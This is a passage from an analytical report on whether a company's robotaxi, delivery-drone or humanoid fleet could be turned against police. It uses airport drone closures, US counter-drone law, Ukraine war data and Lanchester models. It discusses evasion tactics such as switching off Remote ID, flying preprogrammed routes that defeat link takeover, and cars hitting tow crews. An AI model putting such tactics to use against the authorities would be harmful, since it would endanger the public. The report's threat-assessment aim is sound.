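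The police also said they needed more legal powers, although they could already ticket, tow and arrest people for blocking a road. On 14 February the federal government invoked the Emergencies Act, which let it order tow operators to work and banks to freeze protesters' accounts. Police cleared the centre between 18 and 20 February. They may have had little need for the new powers. Police had reopened the Ambassador Bridge, a blocked border crossing in Windsor, Ontario, the day before the government invoked the act. Evidence at the later public inquiry suggested that the Ottawa police had already lined up some tow operators.

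Police would face even fewer legal obstacles to removing driverless cars. California officers may already tow a vehicle that is blocking traffic, and an empty car is not taking part in a protest. The owner might go to court, but a judge would be unlikely to order the police to leave the cars in a junction. Freezing bank accounts would also be more effective against one company than against hundreds of truckers and their donors, though it probably wouldn't work on the first day.

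Reluctance to use force was probably the main cause of delay in Ottawa. Officers faced a large crowd, and police estimated that children were living in about a quarter of the trucks. Early on, the police chief publicly questioned whether there was a policing solution, and he resigned before the operation began. The judge Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, found serious failures of planning and leadership, and poor cooperation between governments. The fear of hurting people would hardly apply to empty cars. If the cars had passengers, as many did in Wuhan, officers would have to get them out first.

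The truckers' presence was also a disadvantage, because people get cold and tired and can be frightened of arrest. Many of the Ottawa drivers left on their own once the police advanced. Robotaxis have no drivers to persuade, so unless the company gave in, officers would have to switch off, drive or tow each car.

A robotaxi blockade should be easier to break up than the one in Ottawa, which lasted three weeks. It seems more likely to last hours or a few days, depending on how many cars the owner had and how soon the police started towing.

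That start could be late because the police might expect the vehicles to leave soon, as the Ottawa police expected of most of the trucks after the first weekend. The truckers had announced that they meant to stay, but a robotaxi company could blame a software fault, and the police would have good reason to believe it after San Francisco and Wuhan.

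## What has happened when states faced unarmed drones at home

Uncertainty has also slowed the police and armed forces when unidentified drones have appeared overhead. Since 2018, reports of a few drones have closed several major European airports, and staff at an American fighter base spent 17 nights watching aircraft they could not identify or stop. Nobody has shown that any of these drones carried a weapon, whereas the police and soldiers on the ground were well armed.

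### Gatwick and Langley

In December 2018, a security officer reported two drones at London's Gatwick Airport, one hovering over a vehicle inside the airport and the other flying along the fence. Managers closed the only runway within minutes, according to DroneXL's *The Gatwick drone is our version of the monster of Loch Ness* (2020).

New drone sightings kept shutting Gatwick's runway over three days. The police put the total closure at 30 hours and The Independent at 33. The closures disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers in the week before Christmas. A huge police operation failed to end the disruption, and the Army eventually came to help, according to Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021).

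Nobody brought down a drone or caught an operator at Gatwick. Police searched up to 26 possible launch sites. They arrested a local couple, held them for about a day and a half and released them without charge. They also ruled out two damaged drones found nearby (Creedy, 2018, *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*). The chief constable accepted that some witnesses might have seen the police's own drones (The Journal, *Some drone sightings at Gatwick may have been of police drones*).

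Sussex Police ran out of leads after nine months but still concluded that at least two drones had been there, because 109 of the 129 sightings came from people they considered credible, such as a pilot, airport workers and police officers (Thompson (2019), in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue*). This is reasonable evidence that the first sightings were of drones. It is weaker evidence for the later ones, because by then everybody at the airport was looking for drones, and even experienced people can misjudge a light at night.

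The managers needed to be sure the sky was empty before reopening. This was difficult because, although a single witness can spot a drone, it is hard to prove that one has gone.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that drones had flown over the area around Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, home to F-22 fighters, on 17 nights in December 2023. Officials estimated that some of the drones were about 20 feet long, far larger than a delivery drone, and flew at more than 100 mph. The Air Force cancelled night training and moved some fighters elsewhere.

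The military did not bring down any of them. According to the Journal, federal law allowed it to shoot at drones near a base only if they posed an imminent threat, and spying did not count as one. Officials considered jamming but worried about cutting off emergency calls and local Wi-Fi. They rejected directed-energy weapons because of the risk to passing aircraft.

The government has never publicly said who flew the drones, and with no wreckage to examine, outsiders can't check the estimates of their size. DefenseScoop's *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* notes that several apparently sophisticated flights over American sites still have no public explanation.

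### Europe in the autumn of 2025

Denmark, Germany and Belgium all closed airports within about six weeks of one another.

| Airport | Date in 2025 | Closure | What witnesses reported | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copenhagen | 22 September | About four hours | Two or three large drones | About 20,000 passengers delayed |
| Aalborg, Denmark | 24 September | About three hours | Several drones with their lights on | A few flights diverted or cancelled |
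| Munich | 2 and 3 October | Overnight, both times | Several sightings, some by police patrols | Nearly 10,000 passengers delayed |
| Brussels | 4 November | Twice in one evening | Drones near the airport | Dozens of flights cancelled |

Nobody brought down a drone at any of the four. Danish police said they decided not to shoot at the drones in Copenhagen because of the passengers, parked aircraft and fuel stores below. In Munich, the drones left before officers could identify them.

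Belgian forces tried to stop drones over Kleine Brogel, an air base widely believed to hold American nuclear bombs. The defence minister, Theo Francken, said that a jammer had failed and a police helicopter had lost the drone it was chasing. Germany, France and Britain then sent counter-drone teams to Belgium.

Some of these drones may never have existed. The Dutch newspaper Trouw and the specialist site Dronewatch examined about 60 drone reports from 11 European countries that autumn. In roughly two-thirds of them, they found no evidence of a drone beyond the report itself. In more than a dozen, the object turned out to be something else, such as an ordinary aircraft or a star.

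When police mistake a star for a drone, their failure to shoot it down is no evidence of how hard drones are to shoot down. The many closures with no drone recovered therefore make drones seem better at escaping than they are. But a false report disrupted an airport about as much as a true one.

### Why officers held back

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can break the same federal law that protects airliners and bring up to 20 years in prison.

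A similar Florida law was tested in June 2024, when a 72-year-old man in Clermont fired a 9 mm pistol at a Walmart delivery drone making a practice delivery about 75 feet up. He told sheriff's deputies he thought drones had been watching him. The bullet hit the part that holds the parcel and did about $2,500 of damage. Prosecutors charged him with offences that included shooting at an aircraft.

One handgun was enough to stop that delivery. The shot was fairly easy because a drone making a delivery hovers low over one spot, and the damage doesn't show that the bullet would have brought the aircraft down. The case is good evidence for the sceptic's view on armour, but little evidence of how hard it is to hit a drone at cruising speed.

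Under other federal laws, local police risked committing a crime by stopping a drone, and perhaps even by trying to find out whose it was. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that jamming a drone could break communications law, taking over its controls could break computer hacking law, and intercepting its signals could break wiretapping law.

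The US Departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security had special powers to counter drones (ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026)), but they could not cover much of the country. According to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and Homeland Security for counter-drone help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times, or about once in every 1,570 requests.

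In December 2025 Congress extended similar powers to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, which it passed as part of the annual defence act. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026), the change exempts police from the wiretapping law and the ban on destroying aircraft, among other laws. A federal rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 sets the conditions for the exemption.

An officer can earn a certificate to detect drones through an online course. A second certificate, for disabling them, takes two weeks at an FBI school in Alabama. Before disabling a drone, a certified officer must judge that it poses a credible threat. The officer must then respond in proportion and use equipment from an approved list.

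According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a police agency must give the FBI 30 days' notice of an operation that might disable drones, submit a plan a week ahead and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching the equipment on. Officers with only the detection certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency.

These steps suit a football match, whose date and place are known in advance, much better than an unexpected drone. The rule relaxes them slightly. A site with continuing operations, such as a prison or a power station, can have a standing plan for up to a year, and an agency that breaks a procedure for the first time avoids a penalty if it acted in good faith and reports itself. Federal agencies have their own powers and don't depend on the local rule.

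Jamming needed separate permission because Section 333 of the Communications Act bans deliberate interference with authorised radio signals. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, said the ban does not apply to the federal government and that trained local officers may jam drones under the new act (FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*). CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the FCC's staff departed from the commission's reading of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026)).

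The new powers cover only aircraft. A city police department could not use them to jam a robotaxi, and would probably need a federal agency to do the jamming or supervise it.

Two drones crossed into Lithuania from Belarus in July 2025, one of them carrying explosives. In September the Lithuanian parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. Earlier rules had generally required a more immediate danger. In principle, soldiers can now act on the violation alone, without having to judge the threat as American officers do.

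That saves time, but it makes it more important to identify the object correctly, and it doesn't solve every airspace problem. In October 2025, balloons carrying smuggled cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly closed Vilnius airport. Germany chose to strengthen its police. Days after the Munich closures, its cabinet backed a bill to let federal officers shoot drones down.

### The 2026 World Cup

American counter-drone teams faced their largest test at the football World Cup, which had 78 matches in 11 US cities over 39 days. On match days the authorities banned unauthorised aircraft within three nautical miles of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet (Shepardson (2026), in *White House official says no weaponized drones seized during FIFA World Cup*).

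Federal teams and their local partners detected nearly 1,700 unauthorised drones, seized 700 and acted more than 400 times to disable or take control of a drone, according to FedScoop's *FBI counter-drone training isn’t keeping pace with demand*. The government opened about 120 federal cases and arrested a dozen people.

The number of seizures overstates how many drones the teams brought down. ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) reported that the teams seized some drones in the air and took others from people's hands. The count of 400 actions is a better guide, though teams may have acted against the same drone more than once.

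The 400 drones disabled out of 1,700 detections do not give a success rate, because officers often had no need to disable a drone if they could find its pilot. Officials said they had spoken to nearly all the people whose drones they seized. Unlike at Gatwick, there was physical proof of drones, because officers seized 700 of them. The other thousand detections may include some false alarms, and the totals do not cover delays to matches.

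A White House official said that none of the seized drones carried a weapon and that the operators were hobbyists and others who didn't know about the restrictions. Such operators don't change course to escape a net, which made the drones easier to catch. Detections were also few, about four per city per day, while a single Zipline delivery site near Dallas may handle up to 800 flights a day.

The defenders had chosen tools for use above crowds. One fires a tethered net and tows the drone away, and another takes over a drone's control link and lands it in a chosen spot. Taking over the link works well against a hobbyist's drone, but it might not work against a delivery drone that follows a stored route and doesn't need commands.

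CSIS wrote during the tournament that officials had roughly 90 seconds after detecting a drone to decide what to do. An Amazon MK30 at cruising speed would cover 1.7 miles in that time, about half the distance from the edge of the no-fly zone to the stadium. Officials would have to recognise the drone, decide who had the authority to act and find a safe place for it to fall. CSIS noted that the commander clearly has that authority on a military base. But the FBI led in some host cities and Homeland Security in others, and local officers worked under federal supervision until the new rule arrived halfway through the tournament.

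### How many officers can do this

By 1 July 2026 the FBI school had trained 61 state and local officers from 46 agencies to disable drones. The United States has more than 18,500 police and prison agencies (Rohlfing, 2026, *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck*), so about one in 400 had a qualified officer.

The FBI said in August that about 500 officers had trained since the rule took effect, but did not say at which level. Most of them probably hold only the detection certificate, because the FBI expected to train just 250 more officers to disable drones by the end of the next fiscal year. DroneXL (2026) reported that the detection course takes about an hour and the government expects 1,500 agencies to complete it within two years.

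One trained officer can't give a city continuous cover. Charles Werner, director of DroneResponders, a nonprofit that helps public agencies use drones, told FedScoop that some departments had sent only one person on the course. They needed 16 hours of cover but got six, because the officer had other duties. In October 2026, 29 state governors asked for more places at the school and for regional courses (Walsh (2026), in *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*).

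Rohlfing, a US Navy officer, wants the FBI to train instructors who would then teach in their own states to a federal standard. This would multiply the number of instructors, though critics worry that standards would drift. It wouldn't help much with a threat this year, but it could by the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles.

Most of the publicised action since the World Cup has still been federal. In August an FBI task force detected 41 unauthorised drones near wildfires around Spokane, Washington, and used electronic equipment to disrupt them and find the pilots. One drone had been enough to ground firefighting aircraft (*FBI Task Force Grounds Drones Disrupting Wash. Wildfire Response* (2026)).

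### A company's drones have an owner

In all of these cases the authorities had far better weapons, but at the airports and at Langley they could make almost no use of them. They could not quickly tell what they were looking at, firing might have hurt people below, and officers were often unsure who could order it. A company that turned its delivery drones against the state would benefit from some of these problems, but much less from the difficulty of identification.

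The drones over Gatwick were anonymous. The United States has nearly 800,000 registered drones and an unknown number of unregistered ones (National Governors Association's *Governors Applaud Congressional Action on Drone Threats*), so finding a stray drone's owner can be hopeless. Delivery companies, by contrast, register their aircraft, hold FAA certificates and fly from known addresses. FAA rules also require most drones to broadcast an identifying number and their position by short-range radio. This system, called Remote ID, works rather like a number plate.

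The police would know at once whose drones these were, so they could also phone the company. If it cooperated, its staff could recall the aircraft within minutes. Officials might lose time if the company did not answer, as San Francisco's did when they waited on Waymo's hotline during the power cut.

The FAA could then order the whole fleet to stop flying. It gave the largest order of this kind on 11 September 2001, when it told every civil aircraft over the United States to land. About 4,500 aircraft landed in roughly two and a half hours, but only because their pilots obeyed.

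If the firm refused, an officer could more easily justify treating any of its drones still flying as a credible threat. Police could get warrants for the company's depots and arrest the people giving the orders. They should not need a counter-drone certificate to seize the drones when they returned to charge.

Bringing down a drone would endanger people underneath even if police knew who owned it. Unless the drones were attacking people, police might do best to clear the streets and wait for the batteries to run down, but the owner could use the drones to watch or distract them in the meantime. There would also still be too few trained officers. Wing alone plans up to 43 bases around Atlanta, and the whole country had 61 qualified local officers in July.

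Airports would still be vulnerable. Controllers would probably close a runway as quickly for a drone they recognised as for an unknown one. The owner would most likely need new software to fly the drones there, because the standard system keeps them inside their permitted area. But the closure should be much shorter than Gatwick's, where nobody knew how many drones there were. Police could compare the aircraft they had seized with the company's registrations and get a fair idea of how many were left.

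New software might also switch off the identifying broadcast. At night, one of the company's drones could then look much like the lights over Langley, and witnesses would start to suspect other lights in the sky too. Officers might chase many false reports as a result, but they would already have the depots' addresses.

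## What wars show about commercial drones, ground robots and humanoids

Soldiers in Ukraine have none of the legal doubts that held officers back at Gatwick and Langley. They shoot at drones, jam them and ram them with other drones every day, so the war provides the largest record anywhere of how cheap machines fare against people who are free to stop them. That record is easy to misread, because most of the famous results come from machines fitted with explosives.

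### Quadcopters that only watch

The closest thing in the war to an unmodified civilian robot is the Mavic, a folding camera drone that the Chinese company DJI sells to hobbyists and film crews. It weighs about two pounds. Both armies fly Mavics over enemy positions, and the crews watching the video tell gunners where their shells are landing.

Ukrainian gunners can often destroy a target with a few shells when a drone corrects their aim, where they once needed dozens, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre based on 38 interviews. She also describes a Ukrainian unit that used commercial drones to find a massed column of Russian armour and halted it with artillery within minutes. By her figures, small drones supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders have, but that includes data from purpose-built military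 drones as well as commercial ones.

An unarmoured machine with almost no payload can therefore be very valuable in a war. But artillery stopped the column, and an owner with a thousand Mavics and no guns could only have watched it drive past.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, found that Ukraine lost as much as 90% of its drones in the first months of the war. Multi-rotor drones lasted about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six, according to Aviation Week's *Ukrainian Conflict Holds Lessons On Dispersal, Munitions*. In 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing roughly 10,000 drones a month, Forces News reported.

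A more recent figure is much higher. In 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that a typical Mavic averaged about 60 sorties and its own drone about 300, according to Army Recognition. The company was selling a competing drone, so its figure for the Mavic may be low. Even so, 60 is twenty times the 2022 figure, though some of the gap could come from different ways of counting or from crews flying in safer places.

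Drone lifespans can also get shorter. Reconnaissance aircraft costing $40,000 to $80,000 used to fly for hundreds of hours, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Fixed-wing drone for the cost of a Daewoo Lanos* (2026) reports that they may now survive only one or a few sorties because Russia has started hunting them with interceptor drones. The aircraft are no more fragile than before, so a drone's lifespan depends at least as much on the defenders' weapons as on its construction.

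A well-equipped defender can bring down many drones. In January 2026 a single Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk brought down 43 Russian drones in 72 hours, according to Euromaidan Press' *We hold the advantage*. The article priced a basic Mavic at roughly $2,200 and sensibly argued that the money mattered less than the scouting flights and artillery corrections the Russians lost.

Bad weather also hinders drones. Molloy describes a Russian vehicle column that drove into Pokrovsk in November 2025 during several days of dense fog, which kept Ukrainian drones from seeing it.

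Even the scout drones are often modified. One soldier told Molloy that an off-the-shelf Mavic can fly about 3 km, while his unit's altered ones could go 15 km out and back if nobody jammed them. Published loss figures do not separate altered drones from unaltered ones. Ukrainian firms have also started building their own small scouts to cope with jamming that defeats consumer models. This is good evidence for the sceptic's premise about command links, at least for drones that need a pilot.

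### What explosives added

The drones that kill people in Ukraine are mostly first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot wearing video goggles flies the drone, which carries an explosive, into the target. The National (2025), reporting on a RUSI study, attributed 70% of Russian deaths and injuries to drones. Forces News' *Drone kills* reported British government estimates that Russia suffered about 415,000 casualties in 2025 and that attack drones now caused up to 80% of them.

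Ukraine's defence ministry has since counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by drones between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, gave the highest percentage, saying that drones made 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Many of those strikes injure nobody.

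All of these numbers come from Ukraine or its supporters, and they are less certain than they look. Molloy attributes about 80% of battlefield casualties to small drones in the paper's introduction but later writes that artillery still causes most of them. Both can't be right, although some of the confusion may come from casualties caused by shells that drones helped to aim. Even if the true share were only half, drones would be among the deadliest weapons of the war.

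FPV drones are deadly because of their explosives. A typical one weighs perhaps 1.5 kg without its warhead. At 60 km/h, a speed that one soldier gave Molloy, it would have about 0.2 kJ of kinetic energy, a tenth of what the smaller Wing delivery drone has at cruising speed. Being hit by one would hurt, but armies wouldn't rely on it as a weapon without the explosive.

Most attack drones also fail. Small Wars Journal estimated that crews launch 16,000 to 17,000 small drones a day and that 80 to 90% of them are lost or cannot complete their missions. That leaves 1,600 to 3,400 successes a day. Longer-range drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres to hit power stations and refineries, do no better. The table combines Small Wars Journal's estimate with Molloy's figures, Petriv's *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*, and a Euromaidan Press (2025) summary of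 a RUSI study.

| Drones | Period | Share that got through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small drones near the front (Small Wars Journal) | Not dated | 10 to 20% completed their missions |
| Russian long-range drones (Petriv) | January to March 2025 | About 5% |
| Russian long-range drones (Petriv) | April to June 2025 | About 15% |
| Russian long-range drones (Molloy) | May 2026 | 8% at most, since Ukraine intercepted 92% |
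| Ukrainian long-range munitions (Euromaidan Press) | Up to late 2025 | Under 10% |
| Ukrainian long-range drones against well-defended sites (Euromaidan Press) | Up to late 2025 | About 10 out of every 100 to 150 |

Armed forces that are ready for drones stop most of them, and the Russian and Ukrainian models fly much farther than any delivery drone, so these rates alone support the sceptical view. But drones can still do serious damage when most are stopped, if enough are launched. In 2025 RUSI was pessimistic about Ukraine's long-range campaign because the few drones that arrived carried small warheads and often did damage that Russia could quickly repair. Ukraine then launched far more of them. Molloy reports that launches grew from 110 in January 2024 to 7,000 by March 2026, and that strikes on at least 15 refineries between January and May 2026 left nearly 40% of Russia's primary refining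 capacity out of action.

Getting a small share of drones past the defenders would achieve much less for a company whose drones are unmodified. If 10% got through, each would be carrying a 5 lb parcel. The exception is a place where a drone's presence alone is disruptive, such as the approach to an airport, where even a false report of a drone has closed runways.

### Drones that jamming can't stop

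Some drones in Ukraine trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, so they need no radio link. A Ukrainian expert first documented a Russian one in March 2024, and Ukraine had its own within about a week. By January 2026, fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 km. Jammers have no effect on them, so soldiers have to hit them, cut the cable or hide.

The cable takes up payload capacity and catches on trees. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, it forced pilots to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. One of Molloy's interviewees described vehicles near Pokrovsk that stopped after 100 metres because discarded cable had wrapped around their wheels. A delivery drone fitted with a cable would no longer be unmodified, and it is hard to imagine a fleet trailing cables across a city's rooftops.

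Some attack drones can now use their own cameras and computers to fly the last stretch to a target after jamming has cut off the pilot. Engineers added this because most wartime drones depend on a pilot until the final seconds. Delivery drones already fly themselves to an address, so their owner would already have some of the onboard autonomy that Ukrainian engineers have been trying to add.

This autonomy is limited, though, because reaching a fixed address is much easier than following a target that moves and tries to escape. One Ukrainian interceptor operator told Molloy that every manufacturer was working on fully autonomous interceptors and that none had succeeded yet. These firms have wartime funding and constant feedback from the front, so a delivery company would be unlikely to do so before them with a software update.

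### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries it had smuggled into Russia, and struck bombers parked at several air bases. The operation, Spiderweb, reached as far as Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought about 20 were hit and perhaps ten of those destroyed.

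Burgess, who mistakenly dates the attack to March, concluded that a determined enemy could "easily" do something similar anywhere in the United States that lacked proper counter-drone defences. "Easily" seems too strong, because professional intelligence officers prepared the operation, and Ukraine's president said this took more than a year and a half.

Spiderweb is still the hardest case to explain by comparing the two sides' weapons. Russia had air defences, armed guards and one of the world's largest armies, but they were of little use during the attack. Much of the Ukrainian planning went into getting the drones close to the bases unnoticed. A delivery company's drones are already close to many important places without arousing suspicion.

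A company would not have the explosives. An unmodified drone that flew into a parked bomber might dent it or break something delicate, and the air force would have to inspect the bomber before flying it again, but it would not burn. Adding explosives would take people and materials that the authorities watch for.

### Ground robots

In April 2026 Ukraine announced that its robots had captured a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary by the defence analyst Jacob Parakilas, called this a milestone but warned against overstating it. Most uncrewed ground vehicles run on wheels or tracks, because these are cheap, simple and easy to repair. They can't climb, jump or wade as a soldier can, and many enemy positions are in places that no wheeled machine can reach.

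Parakilas also pointed out that people still steer most of these robots from a distance. An enemy can jam the radio link, and bad weather or a hill can interrupt it. A fibre-optic cable avoids these problems but limits how far the robot can go, and an explosion can cut it. A more autonomous robot would need either an expensive onboard computer or a link to a computer elsewhere.

He used Waymo's cars to illustrate how hard autonomy is even on streets with lane markings. But robotaxis can already drive themselves on paved city streets, so the objections about terrain and jamming are weak against them and much stronger against humanoids.

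Ground robots carried out a record 66,000 missions for Ukraine in the first half of 2026, or about 365 a day, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Ukraiński Terminator”. Pierwsze roboty humanoidalne przechodzą testy* (2026). Molloy found that they mostly carry supplies and fetch the wounded. Some soldiers spend 90 to 120 days in positions that no crewed vehicle can reach, and machines bring them ammunition, food and water.

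The robots help soldiers hold ground, but there is little sign that they can hold it alone. In RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, the land warfare specialist Robert Tollast says ground drones would probably struggle to do so and compares them to tanks without infantry. Molloy says much the same about aircraft. Even robots built for the army are bad at holding a place against people who want it back, so on this point the war strongly supports the sceptic.

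Carrying supplies is the wartime job that delivery drones could do unmodified. Ukrainian crews use much heavier drones to fly sacks of about 15 kg to cut-off platoons at night. An Amazon MK30 would need seven trips to move the same weight. Supply flights would matter only if the drones' owner had people on the ground to feed, and a company whose plan relied on robots might not.

### Humanoids

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in 2026 to test them in supply and reconnaissance work away from combat. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that the batteries ran down too soon, damp and dust got into the robots, and the robots could not carry heavy loads. The testers also wanted stronger joints and a robot that could get up by itself after a fall.

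Two robots are a very small sample, but a manufacturer has no reason to invent faults in its own product. The faults it reported include payload and endurance, which are two of the sceptic's premises. The company says its next model can carry 91 kg and withstand rain, and it plans to begin production in early 2027. However, it was short of cash in late October and paid its staff late, so the new model may take longer.

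The company does not rule out an armed version if the US military asks for one, as long as a person makes the final decision to use force. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026) reported that Phantoms could carry weapons from 2027.

In September 2026 Ukraine's Fedorov called for the first "confirmed battlefield result using a humanoid robot" within six months, which implies that nobody had achieved one by then. Parakilas (2026), in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?*, expected wheeled and tracked machines to keep their advantage over two-legged ones because they are simpler, cheaper and lower to the ground. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, reached a similar view.

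The US Army is also looking into humanoids. In September 2026 it named five winners from 103 proposals in the xTechHumanoid competition, according to TechSpot's *US Army backs humanoid robot with ballistic protection for future battlefield missions* (2026). One was Alex, a Florida research institute's humanoid, which has 29 joints and some resistance to bullets or flying fragments. The article does not specify what Alex can withstand.

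Two of the other four winners were power systems. So an army that expects its robots to come under fire is spending money on armour and longer-lasting power, which household and warehouse humanoids lack. This is some of the best evidence for the sceptical view, because the army is not trying to persuade anyone.

This may not remain true of battery power for long. The Army runs the programme partly to find technology that also has commercial uses, so a better battery could end up in civilian humanoids within a few years. Armour is less likely to spread, since few people would pay for a bulletproof household robot.

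Chinese manufacturers made about 95% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, according to TechSpot's *China is preparing humanoid robots for combat* (2026). The article describes a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese military and research documents. In one paper, researchers imagined six robots, some humanoid and some on four legs or wheels, splitting into two teams to clear a building floor by floor alongside soldiers. They thought the equipment would be ready in five to ten years. Other proposals covered patrols, supply and work inside tunnels and ships.

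Walia (2026) reports in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* that the Chinese army's newspaper has urged researchers to hurry and called the robots "combatants". Walia, a robotics researcher, thinks engineers have largely solved the mechanical problems. He cites the humanoid Tiangong Ultra, which ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds in August, faster than any human ever has.

That result is a great improvement on the robot's half marathon in 2025. But the sprint took place on a flat, dry floor and lasted under nine seconds, whereas the Phantoms had trouble with mud, falls and long hours. Against police in a city, a humanoid would probably perform somewhere between the two, because pavements are firmer than Ukrainian fields but people there would resist it.

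### From the front line to a city

Ukraine needed an enormous supply of drones. According to Molloy, Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, when the army used more than 200,000 a month. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, estimated that a single brigade needed about 2,500 FPV drones a month and was using several hundred. Wing's plan for Atlanta totals a little over 1,000 aircraft, which would last less than four hours at the rate Ukraine used drones in 2025.

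The comparison is unfair to Wing, because its delivery drones return from their flights, while most FPV drones do not, and because a city is much smaller than the front. But a company in conflict with the state could not replace lost drones, because its suppliers would stop shipping and police would occupy its depots.

Both armies have also had to change their equipment constantly. The teams behind Ukraine's long-range drones make major changes every four to six weeks, and one of Molloy's interviewees said developments near the front were changing weekly. A company can send out new software in a day, but neither it nor the police would have time to redesign hardware during a confrontation that lasted hours or days.

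Drones did not win the war by themselves either. Justin Bronk of RUSI said in 2025 that Ukraine, although it led the world in using them, "is still being pushed back by Russian forces", Forces News reported. The drones worked alongside artillery and infantry, which a robot company does not have.

A company's drones would probably last longer over a city in the first few hours than a Mavic did over the front in 2022. Wartime loss rates come from soldiers who expect drones at any moment and can jam and shoot freely. American police mostly lack interceptors and the training to use them, and they have to consider the people below.

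After that the advantage would shift, because armies attack drone crews as well as drones. Ukraine's eastern command said it destroyed 45 Russian drones and put 39 drone teams out of action on 14 January 2026, during heavy fighting. Military crews hide, but police could find a delivery company easily because they already have its addresses.

Some of the wartime fear of drones might also carry over, though perhaps not much. One of Molloy's interviewees said that the sound of a drone was terrifying even when it was unarmed, because people assumed it was about to kill them. That assumption is reasonable in Ukraine, where, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian crews attack civilians with small drones within 15 to 20 km of the front, so persistently that observers call it a "human safari".

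People whose groceries arrive by drone associate the sound with deliveries, so an empty threat from a delivery company might only puzzle them. If a drone hurt somebody, they could become afraid within minutes. Officers might then have to clear the streets because of hundreds of drones that could not do much harm.

The war provides very little evidence about robotaxis. Neither army has needed to block a road with driverless cars, since both have mines and artillery.

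## What models of numbers and cost show

Wartime evidence about robotaxis is so scarce that arithmetic is the best way to judge whether a large fleet could make up for each machine's weakness. Military analysts use a standard set of equations for this, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

### Lanchester's equations

Suppose B robots face R officers. Each officer removes α robots an hour, and each robot puts β officers an hour out of action. Then:

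- dB/dt = −αR
- dR/dt = −βB

Each side shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the other. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that αR² − βB² stays constant, so the officers win if αR² is larger at the start, and the robots win if βB² is. A side's strength is therefore proportional to the effectiveness of each member and to the square of its numbers. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) gives the example of a force twice as large as its enemy whose members are each a third as effective. The larger force wins because 2² is more than 3.

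This square law is the best mathematical reason to think that many weak machines could beat a few strong defenders, but it assumes that every machine does some harm. Unarmed robots that only stand in the way have β = 0, so the officers lose nobody and clear N robots in time N/(αR). Ten times as many robots take ten times as long to clear. RAND's comparison of the world's robots with the federal workforce would be alarming under the square law, but if the robots are harmless, greater numbers only delay their defeat.

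The result is very sensitive to the assumption that robots put no crews out of action. Suppose 1,000 robots face 40 crews, and each crew removes 1.5 robots an hour. The robots outnumber the crews 25 to 1, and the model squares that ratio to get 625, so the robots would win in the model if each put more than 1.5/625, or 0.0024, crews out of action per hour. Across the whole fleet, that is about 2.4 crews in the first hour. Cars that deliberately hit people might reach that rate.

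In practice, a car that hits something may not drive again, and the police would stop sending unprotected crews, so neither α nor β would stay constant. MacKay also notes that the equations fit real battles rather badly, including the tank battle at Kursk in 1943. The model of the harmless case is more reliable because the crews are working through a queue of jobs, and the only thing to estimate is how fast they work.

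### Clearing a thousand cars

If 1,000 robotaxis stopped in the streets and 40 tow-truck crews each cleared 1.5 cars an hour, the crews would clear 60 cars an hour and finish in about 17 hours. These inputs are assumptions, and the table shows how the time changes with some others.

| Assumption | Time to clear |
| --- | --- |
| 40 crews, and the cars stay put | 17 hours |
| 20 crews | 33 hours |
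| 80 crews | 8 hours |
| 40 crews; half the cars they approach drive off and block another street, wasting 10 minutes each time | 21 hours |
| The same, but nine in ten drive off | 54 hours |
| 40 crews; the owner sends 30 more cars an hour | 33 hours |
| 40 crews; 96% of the cars drive away for good | 40 minutes |

The last row assumes that the same share of stopped cars would drive away by themselves as in San Francisco's power cut, when Waymo wanted them off the road. Whether the owner cooperates therefore matters more than any plausible number of tow trucks.

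The row with reinforcements is the worst for the police, because the queue would never shrink if the owner could add 60 cars an hour. But a fleet of 3,000 cars would run out after 50 hours, even if all the cars were in one city.

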